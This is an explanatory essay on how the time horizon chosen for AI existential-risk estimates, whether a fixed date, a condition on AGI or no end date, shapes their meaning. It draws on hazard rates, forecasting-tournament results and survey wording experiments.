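# How the Choice of Time Horizon Shapes Conclusions in AI Risk Analysis

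## What a time horizon is and the kinds used in AI risk estimates

Every estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) covers some stretch of future time, called its time horizon. The horizon may be the years up to a date such as 2030 or 2100, a period that follows some event, or the whole of the future. To see how much the horizon matters, suppose an analyst answers four questions on the same day about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. She says 3% for the period up to the end of 2030, 17% for the period up to 2100, 20% if artificial general intelligence arrives, and 19% for the whole of the future.

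All four answers are truthful and come from one set of beliefs. She thinks artificial general intelligence has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 90% chance by 2100 and a 95% chance of ever arriving. She also thinks that, whenever it arrives, it brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, perhaps after a delay of some years, and that AI will cause no catastrophe without it. If the journalist printed her 3% beside another expert's 20%, readers would think the two disagreed when they may not. Published estimates mix these kinds of answer, so their readers can make the same mistake.

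Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, requires only that it be as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not precisely define AGI or superintelligence (roughly, AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) because, he says, his argument does not depend on exact definitions. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive usually do depend on how it is defined.

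An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, gave two examples in which people survive: a collapse so thorough that humanity can never rebuild and lives by foraging, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and that humanity can never escape. The people who estimate the probability of such outcomes include AI researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

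### Five kinds of horizon

A *fixed-date estimate* is the probability that something happens by a named calendar date, as in "there is a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030." A *rolling window* has a fixed length and starts on the day someone states the estimate, as in "there is a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe within the next ten years." If someone repeats that sentence a year later, the window ends a year later too.

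An exchange in September 2026 mixed the two. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, an alignment-science lead at the company, replied "Jacob is correct here" and put his own probability above 10% "within the next decade". Coxon's period ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, while Hubinger's runs to September 2036. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, but his probability covers a period more than twice as long, and he did not say how much of the 10% he would place before 2030. Axios' coverage had the same inconsistency. The article above opened with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", while *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published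 the same day, referred to "the next decade".

A *conditional estimate* is the probability of an outcome given that some other event occurs, such as "if AGI arrives, there is a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe." The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a claim of this form, with a probability close to certainty. Adler's review of the book stresses that superintelligence will kill nobody if AI progress tapers off before reaching it. A reader could accept the book's whole argument and still give a low probability of extinction by 2030, because they think nobody will have built superintelligence by then.

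An *event-anchored window* starts at an event rather than a calendar date, as in "there is a 15% chance of catastrophe within ten years of AGI." It is in effect a conditional estimate with a time limit. Without the limit, "if AGI arrives" doesn't specify whether a disaster two centuries later counts. However, forecasters need to be able to date the event. Bostrom warns in a footnote that there may be no specific moment at which anyone launches superintelligence, only a more continuous process of advances and deployments. He thinks a model with a single launch still shows the structure of the problem well enough, and for his purposes it probably does. But if two forecasters date AGI three years apart, their windows will also start three years apart.

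Last, an *open-ended estimate* gives the probability that something ever happens, as in "there is a 19% chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe."

People often use the single label "p(doom)" for several of these. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists among its meanings the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that people die shortly after AGI, or shortly after superintelligence, given that it exists. A footnote adds the open-ended use. King objects that each version depends on a different question. Doubting that today's language models can lead to AGI is a reason for a low estimate over ten years, but it doesn't affect the estimate of what would happen if AGI did arrive. That estimate depends on whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence and how hard it is to align (to make it pursue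 the goals that people intend). Two people can therefore argue about p(doom) without finding out which of these questions they disagree on.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the testing organisation METR, uses "time horizon" in a different sense. It reports the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. This measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete and is unrelated to how far into the future a forecast extends.

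### The four parts of a complete risk statement

Others can check an estimate or compare it with another only if its author states the outcome, the period, the condition and the date of the estimate.

It is easy to give a p(doom) without defining the outcome clearly. A commenter on King's essay imagined Alice giving a p(doom) of 90% and Bob giving 5%, though both think it very likely that humanity will lose power to AI. Alice counts that as doom, while Bob counts only AI killing people. Their real disagreement, which can't be seen from the two percentages, is over whether building AI is worth such a loss of power.

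The most common fault in stating the period is leaving out when it ends. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom Axios quoted, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". "The next few years" has no definite end, so nobody can say exactly when the warning will have expired.

The condition is whatever the author assumes about the world, especially about what people will do. McAleese's discussion shows how much it can change an estimate. Ord's estimate of about 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI this century already accounts for a serious effort to reduce the risk. McAleese would have guessed 50% if someone had built a superintelligence in 2022, when alignment research had not got far, and perhaps 90% or more with no alignment research at all. These figures do not contradict one another, because their conditions differ. (Ord's also includes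 the chance that nobody builds such a system this century, which McAleese's two leave out.) In a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, Yudkowsky objects to a bare probability of doom partly for this reason. He writes that one wants "action-conditional doom", the probability given a particular course of action. He would rather people discussed the least demanding policy that would prevent extinction.

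The date an estimate was made matters most for a rolling window, because readers can't tell when the window ends without knowing when it began. It also matters for estimates with a fixed end date. An estimate of "ten per cent by 2100" covers eighty years if made in 2020 but only ten if made in 2090.

Hubinger's sentence does fairly well by this standard, lacking only the condition. The outcome is that AI kills all humans, the period is ten years, and the date is 8 September 2026. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to, so the figure might be the risk if things go on as they are. It might equally be his overall estimate, with some allowance for governments stepping in. The risk could differ a good deal between these two readings.

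### Cumulative probability and hazard rate

A single risk estimate for a long period doesn't show how the risk is spread over the years. Two ideas from the study of ordinary hazards, typically illustrated with floods, help describe that spread.

American officials base flood insurance on the "100-year flood", a flood so large that the chance of one at least that size is 1% in any given year. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* reports that a house on land such a flood would cover has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The 1% is a *hazard rate*: the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. The 26% is a *cumulative probability*: the chance that the event has happened at least once by the end of a longer period. It is less than 30% because some houses flood in more than one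 year, and adding the thirty annual chances would count those houses more than once.

The condition "given that it has not happened yet" matters a great deal for human extinction, because extinction can happen only once. The hazard rate for 2050 therefore applies only to futures in which people are still alive at the start of that year. The condition hardly matters for floods, since a river can flood two years in a row.

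The term "100-year flood" also misleads people because it sounds like a waiting time. On one river in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years. USGS now encourages people to give the chance per year as a percentage instead. Similarly, a 1% yearly risk of an AI-caused event does not mean that the event is a century away.

Hazard rates can also change. Construction, new dams and shifts in climate alter the chance of a flood, so what was once a 100-year flood may now be more or less frequent. Bostrom's paper includes a more striking example, though he uses it for another purpose. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die at a rate of roughly 0.05% to 0.08% a year. A person who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 years, but nobody lives that long because the rate climbs with age. To estimate risk over a century, a forecaster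 therefore needs a view of how this year's hazard rate will change, and forecasts of AI risk depend mostly on that view. Someone might think present AI systems pose negligible danger, but expect the danger to rise steeply as more capable systems appear and to fall again if those turn out well.

Cumulative probability never falls as the period lengthens. It levels off if the hazard rate drops to nearly zero, and keeps rising if the rate stays well above zero.

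### State risks and transition risks

Whether the curve levels off depends on the type of risk. The usual distinction is between a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, and a *transition risk* (also called a step risk), which people run once, while passing through a change. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Asteroids are a state risk. Unless someone learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, simply because of the extra year. Nuclear war is a man-made example, since it remains possible for as long as countries keep nuclear weapons.

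Bostrom's 2026 paper compares the two using the example of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it increases over time and adds up. Surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years.

The probability of a state risk depends heavily on the length of the horizon, so a percentage with no period attached means very little. For a transition risk, the probability depends on whether the transition falls inside the horizon. The imagined analyst's 3% for 2030 is low mainly because she doubts that AGI will have arrived by then. Her one-in-five estimate of how dangerous AGI is stays the same for every date.

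Writers usually model AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, as a transition risk. McAleese reasons that the risk is close to zero before anyone builds a superintelligence, jumps when the first one appears, and then stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence exists that can prevent later ones from doing harm. The argument depends mostly on this last step, which could fail because it assumes that the first aligned system comes early enough, and has enough power, to guard against all the rest. McAleese also describes a world in which computer hardware is so cheap that anyone can build a superintelligence on a personal computer, and expects potentially very high state risk there. Bostrom's point about gradual deployment supports treating takeover more like a state risk, since a transition that takes twenty years looks much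 like a state to the people living through it.

Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, fits the other pattern better. The second Axios article gives the example of AI helping bad actors create biological or chemical weapons. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, more than a system that escapes control. Once those barriers are lower, people may try year after year, and the cumulative chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows for as long as the means remain available and the defences remain weak.

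Misuse does not fit exactly into either category. McAleese classes synthetic biology as a step risk, on the view that humanity has to get through the arrival of each such technology. The first years, before defences catch up, could well be the worst. It seems fair to treat the arrival of cheap weapons as a step risk and living with them afterwards as a state risk. An analyst who combines takeover and misuse in one estimate for 2100 may then be adding a risk that is over by 2040 to one that is still building up in 2099.

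## Choosing between a fixed date, a condition and no end date

Anyone who estimates AI risk must first decide whether the estimate will end at a fixed date, depend on an event such as the arrival of AGI, or have no end date. The choice is largely a trade-off between including all the harms that matter and being able to check the forecast. A forecast that ends in 2030 leaves out a catastrophe in 2031, which would be just as bad as one in 2030, but people can find out fairly soon how good the forecaster was.

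### Fixed dates

The best argument for a fixed date is that it allows a forecast to be proved wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Because the questions had dates, the review could show that superforecasters and experts scored about equally well and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

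Dates also suit institutions, because legislatures set budgets by the year and ministers hold office for a few years at a time. They can plan around "by 2030" more easily than "after AGI". A date also commits the author to a deadline, since a warning about the period to the end of 2030 expires on 1 January 2031. A rolling window has the same advantages if its author records the day it starts.

A date alone does not make a forecast checkable, though. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts. One forecast from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check against the actual figure. Another, from 1964, predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can judge this one, despite its dates, because it didn't specify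 how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

The main weakness of a fixed date is that it excludes harm that occurs just after it. The imagined analyst gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. These multiply to 5%, but her estimate for 2030 was only 3%. The other two percentage points are the chance that AGI built by the deadline causes a catastrophe after it. A government that planned only to 2030 would therefore leave out two-fifths of the risk from systems built within its planning period. A second estimate for a later date, such as 2035, is an easy way to catch this. If it is much higher, the choice of date matters a great deal.

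A fixed-date estimate also combines when AGI will arrive with how dangerous it will be. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 5% chance of then causing a catastrophe straight away. Another thinks these chances are 6% and 50%. Both report a 3% risk of catastrophe by 2030, which hides their disagreement. If a breakthrough made AGI by 2030 nearly certain, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to about 5% and the second's to about 50%.

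### Conditions and windows that start from an event

If the same two forecasters had given conditional estimates, readers would have seen 5% and 50% from the start. Conditional estimates can also remain useful when forecasts about timing are wrong. If AGI arrives in 2045, an estimate for the period to 2030 will have expired long before, but "if AGI arrives, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe" will still apply. An event-anchored window keeps this advantage and adds a deadline, so people can eventually resolve the question.

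Forecasters can score a conditional forecast only if the condition is met. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of a trader in a conditional prediction market who pays $0.12 for a contract and gets the money back if the condition fails. The refund is fair to the trader, but nobody finds out whether 12% was a good estimate. Similarly, a forecaster could publish "if AGI arrives" estimates for a whole career without any of them being scored.

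People also have to agree on whether the event has happened. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute the meaning of AGI and even of its two ingredients, intelligence and generality. A narrow definition settles the matter but can make a forecast less useful. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had together put the chance at 96%. The question defined a match by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was so diluted that the answer meant little for policy.

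Another workaround is to name a judge who decides whether the condition has been met. One XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. Anyone answering has to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress, and Muehlhauser adds that a judge may be unwilling or unable to rule when the time comes.

An estimate of the risk if AGI arrives holds up despite mistakes about timing only if AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes. It may well be more dangerous if it comes early, before safety research has caught up. A forecaster might put the danger at 40% if AGI arrives by 2030 and 13% if it arrives later. If she gives early arrival a 25% chance and late arrival a 70% chance, she would publish an average risk, given that AGI arrives, of about 20%. If it then becomes clear that AGI is coming in 2029,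 her published figure is half what it should be. She can avoid this by giving a separate estimate for each period in which AGI might arrive.

### Why a conditional probability is not a causal claim

Separate estimates for early and late arrival can also be misread as measuring the effect of a delay. Suppose an analyst reports a 26% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2030 and 18% if it arrives later. A regulator who delayed AGI would not necessarily cut the risk by eight points, because these conditional probabilities describe what to expect after learning when AGI arrived, rather than the effect of changing when it arrives.

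The analyst could hold these views while believing that the arrival date itself has no effect on the risk. Suppose she sees a 50% chance of an all-out race between AI companies, and assume for simplicity that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. In a race, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and brings a 30% chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Without a race, both figures are 10%. Four-fifths of the futures with AGI by 2030 then include a race, so the average risk in them is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. Only two-fifths of the futures with later AGI include a race, so the average risk in them is 18%. The risk is higher in the early futures only because more of them include a race. A law that delayed AGI without stopping the race would not lower the risk.

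*Prediction Markets are Confounded* illustrates confounding with traders who bet on whether the United States will suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton wins the presidency. Whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both her chance of winning and the chance of an attack. The market can therefore show a link between her victory and an attack even if electing her would not make one more likely.

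Estimates that depend on a policy can mislead in the same way. Governments are most likely to halt AI development after a frightening accident, so catastrophe could be more common in futures with a halt even if halting helps. An unconditional forecast can mislead a policymaker too. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined people who are certain they would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth. They could truthfully put the risk of extinction by asteroid near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Someone choosing a policy needs to compare what would happen with and without it in the same circumstances.

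### No end date

An open-ended estimate covers all the extinction risk that matters morally. Extinction is permanent, and it would be strange to care about it in 2099 but not in 2101. Estimates for shorter periods also set a minimum for the open-ended estimate. Katja Grace, who has led several large surveys of AI researchers, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 5% chance within a hundred years implies at least a 5% chance over all time.

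Nobody can usefully check an estimate that has no end date. As long as no catastrophe has happened, the forecaster can always say that one may still come, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check the estimate.

The arithmetic causes trouble as well. If *h* is the hazard rate per year and *n* the number of years, then for any constant *h* above zero:

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ → 100% as *n* grows; at *h* = 1%, it is 63% after 100 years and 99.3% after 500.

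With no end date, the total probability approaches 100% even if the hazard rate varies, as long as the rate never drops below some fixed level above zero. But if the rate is 1% a year for the first ten years and halves every ten years after that, the total never passes about 18%. Two people can therefore agree exactly about the next ten years and still give answers of about 18% and nearly 100%, because they disagree about the hazard rate after that.

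Asking how much of the probability falls after 2100 exposes this. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, recommend a question format that would do much the same. Forecasters say whether a nuclear weapon will ever be used in combat and, if so, by what date they think the chance that it has happened reaches 25%, 50% or 75%. An analyst who answers both parts keeps the full scope of an open-ended estimate and commits to dates.

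### How accuracy falls with distance

Most of the evidence on distant forecasts comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts over many years and later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". People often quote this as a limit on all forecasting. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller drop than the claim had led him to expect. The comparison was between forecasts one or two years ahead and forecasts mostly three to five years ahead, because hardly any longer ones had come due.

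In the 2024 paper, which fills part of that gap, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which borders would change. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The benchmark is a rule that gives every country the same probability, set with hindsight to the true frequency of change.

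| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: benchmark | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In every column, errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts were. This is partly because more changes in 25 years than in five, which makes the benchmark worse too. The nuclear experts did no better than the benchmark at five years but made half its error at 25. On borders, expertise did not help at any time range. How far ahead people can usefully forecast seems to depend heavily on the subject.

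This study gives only weak support for forecasting AI decades ahead. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately picked things that change slowly. AI changes quickly, and the XPT's participants misjudged it within three years. Older forecasting exercises don't help much either. Muehlhauser found that they rarely included confidence levels, that few offered a simple method to compare against, and that the people behind even the best-known studies had apparently never checked their forecasts. He concluded that we can learn little from these exercises about whether long-range forecasting succeeds or fails.

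Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 group how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. Experts on proliferation gave an average of 5% for the next ten years, and the others gave 13%. For the next hundred years, the averages were 40% and 42%. By 2022 the experts had the better scores on nuclear war, but this did not help in judging the hundred-year risk, because the two groups' forecasts for it were nearly the same. A single nuclear attack in the first decade would also have given the experts the worse scores.

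### Whether the estimates are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger objection that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use at all. A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also rely on a trusted theory, as scientists do when they use physics and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones happen, but no such theory covers technological progress and how people govern it.

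That leaves personal judgement, and the estimates differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* compares the tournament's long-range figures to an opinion poll.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not show which forecasters to believe, because exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably by Brier score, and about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.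 The XPT results fit this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risk, although with only 38 questions the analysis could have missed a weak correlation.

Choosing a nearer date does not answer the objection, because an estimate of extinction by 2030 has no more past cases behind it than one for 2100. A nearer date does help with AI milestones and economic effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can usefully predict. They also accept that risk forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they oppose a government restricting people's freedom based on an estimate it cannot justify to those people.

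Grace replies, also in the AI Impacts FAQ, that policy decisions are bets on the future anyway. A government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, has already guessed how large the benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide. She doesn't claim the forecasts are reliable, and would usually rather people responded to them with urgent analysis than acted on the exact figures.

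Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and another reader asked how they could know that if the forecasts are so uncertain. In a footnote to the essay, they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable position in a democracy, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk.

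Grace seems right that a government cannot avoid estimating the risk by declining to write down a number. But an estimate that could be 3% or 0.3% is too imprecise to settle how much to spend. In practice the two sides are fairly close, because Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible estimates, and someone still has to provide that range.

Their more recent work is about how AI will change society and how fast. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which it counted as "normal" despite their large effects. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and plan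 to get early warning of it by regularly testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities, and they want society's resilience to harm to become central to managing the risks.

If many of AGI's effects come years after AGI itself, a time window that starts when AGI arrives needs to be long. A window of one or two years would miss those effects.

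### Which horizon suits which user

Most users need more than one estimate, because one kind of horizon is often strong where another is weak. The table gives a main horizon and a second estimate for each user.

| User | Main horizon | Reason | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Several fixed dates, the first only a few years away | Others can score the early answers | The danger if AGI arrives |
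| Regulator | A fixed date that matches the budget or review cycle | Officials have to act by the calendar | The same risk five or ten years later |
| Developer | A window that starts when a system passes a stated capability threshold | The company has some control over when that happens | The risk by a fixed date, for outsiders to check |
| Funder | Separate conditional estimates for early and late AGI | Work that pays off slowly helps only if AGI is late | An open-ended estimate, with the share that falls after 2100 |

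## Wording the question for a survey or forecasting panel

People with the same beliefs can give very different forecasts depending on how a question mentions time. Researchers measure this effect by randomly assigning people to different wordings. The groups are alike on average, so a gap between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. Most of the evidence for this effect in AI forecasts comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Events have made some of its forecasts out of date, but the gaps between the groups are still useful to anyone writing a question today.

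### Asking for a probability or for a year

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used two formats to ask when AI would reach a milestone. In the *fixed-years format*, respondents estimated the probability that AI would reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the *fixed-probabilities format*, they estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A random half of the respondents answered every timing question in the fixed-years format, and the other half in the fixed-probabilities format.

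One milestone was human-level AI, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median raw answers, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) extracted from the survey data.

| Chance of human-level AI | Years away, fixed-probabilities format | Years away, fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
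| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 50 | More than 40 (the question offered no later date) |

The estimated wait for a 10% or a 50% chance was twice as long in the fixed-years format as in the fixed-probabilities format. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, which put the 50% point 34 years away in the fixed-years format and 17 in the fixed-probabilities format. They weighted the two formats equally and published a combined date of 2047. The fixed-probabilities format alone would have given a date of about 2040, and the fixed-years format about 2057.

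Other surveys show the same effect. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from 296 researchers in a survey that began in late 2019. They used a somewhat less demanding definition of human-level AI, machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. After allowing for respondents' backgrounds, they found that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the effect in the group's 2016 survey too, and among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The effect therefore isn't limited to AI experts, although all these questions were about AI.

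Nobody has shown which format is more accurate, or what causes the gap. One possible cause is that asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will. Some respondents rejected this assumption and wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. That is probably why the mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years. Others with the same doubt may have named a year anyway. In the fixed-years format, a doubter can give a low probability for every date.

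The gap carries over into any risk estimate that uses these timelines. Suppose human-level AI brings a 20% chance of immediate catastrophe. The median answers put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at 50% in one format and 30% in the other, so the risk by 2043 would be 10% or 6%. An organiser who needs arrival dates should therefore give each format to a random half of the panel and publish both results. For questions about catastrophe, the fixed-years format is usually the only practical one, because someone who puts the total risk at 5% cannot name a year when it reaches 10%.

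How the milestone is described also matters. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds much the same as every task. The combined 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. They could not explain the gap, but only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question followed a series about particular jobs. Adamczewski found seven papers that cited at least one of the two results, and six of them gave only the result for tasks.

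### How easily people overlook the horizon

Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* calls forecasts without a time frame "absurd" and says that forecasters routinely make them (quoted in Econlib, 2015). But stating a time frame does not guarantee that people will use it. The book describes an experiment by the psychologist Barbara Mellers on forecasts about Syria in early 2012. Some forecasters estimated the chance that the Assad regime would fall within three months, others estimated it for six months, and nobody saw both questions.

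Ordinary forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. These answers imply that if the regime survived the first three months, it would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three, which hardly anyone could have believed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted this result. He expected people to answer the easier question of whether the arguments for the regime's fall were stronger than those against it, and that answer doesn't depend on the number of months.

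Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. At a constant hazard rate, a 15% risk over three months implies about 28% over six, so their answers fit a hazard rate that declines slightly with time. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters was unusually wide on this question. On other questions that Mellers studied, ordinary forecasters did adjust for the length of the period, but not enough.

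*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists this sensitivity to time among the skills that superforecasters acquired for the task. If people can learn it, the organiser of a small panel can teach it before asking any questions. The organiser of a large survey usually can't, and most AI researchers have had no such training, so they too may well overlook the horizon in a question about extinction.

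### Extinction with and without a hundred-year limit

The 2023 survey can be used to check this, because each respondent saw one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The shares in the last column come from the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

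| Cause and horizon in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no end date | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no end date | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |

Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points. Respondents may have ignored the limit, as the ordinary forecasters did with Syria, or they may have thought that nearly all the risk falls within those 100 years.

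The medians don't show which explanation is right. People favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can stay the same while many answers shift. The means help only a little more, because the answers varied so widely that the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to four points. The clearest evidence is in the last column, where the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was six points lower with the limit. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred surveys, so at least some respondents probably noticed the limit.

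Whether respondents gave the time limit enough weight depends on when they expected dangerous AI to arrive. The mean with the limit is 89% of the mean without it, so on average they placed about nine-tenths of the risk before late 2123. In the survey's original analysis, as Adamczewski reproduces it, the chance that AI can do all tasks reaches 80% by 2110. If the danger is the same whenever such AI arrives, and catastrophe follows quickly, then roughly four-fifths of the risk should fall before 2110 and a little more before 2123, which is close to nine-tenths. But the chance that AI can do all occupations reaches only 50% by 2110, and on that forecast respondents placed far too much of the risk before late 2123. The second explanation is therefore reasonable for someone who agrees with the survey's answers about tasks, but hard to defend for someone who agrees with those about occupations.

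A century is too long to show whether respondents took the date into account. A limit of 2031 would have been a much better test, because the forecast for tasks reached only 20% by then. Respondents who considered the date would have given about a fifth of 16.2%, or roughly 3%, while those who ignored it would have given about 16%. Without such a test, the survey is weak evidence that researchers neglect horizons. It is also weak evidence that they expect a catastrophe soon, since a risk that falls mostly "within the century" could be fifty years away.

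The third question in the table shows how much wording other than the horizon can matter. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 points higher than those asked about AI advances in general, and their median was twice as high. Naming a particular cause changed the answers more than a hundred-year limit did. An organiser who wants to measure the effect of a horizon should therefore keep every other word the same.

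### Putting several horizons in front of the same person

Respondents separated horizons much more clearly when they saw two at once. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. They gave one answer for "within two years of that point" and another for "within thirty years". The median answers were 20% and 80%.

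Both blanks were part of one question, so the same people answered them (298 filled in the first and 297 the second). A different group filled in a similar pair of blanks about AI that is vastly better than people at all professions. Their median answers were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty years.

These results don't prove that seeing two horizons stops people from neglecting the horizon. Thirty years is fifteen times as long as two, and the outcome wasn't extinction. Some people may also have taken the two blanks as a hint that their answers should differ, and written a larger number in the second without much thought. A cleaner experiment would give the two-year question to one random group, the thirty-year question to another and both to a third. Still, the answers show that AI researchers can distinguish between horizons when a question draws attention to them.

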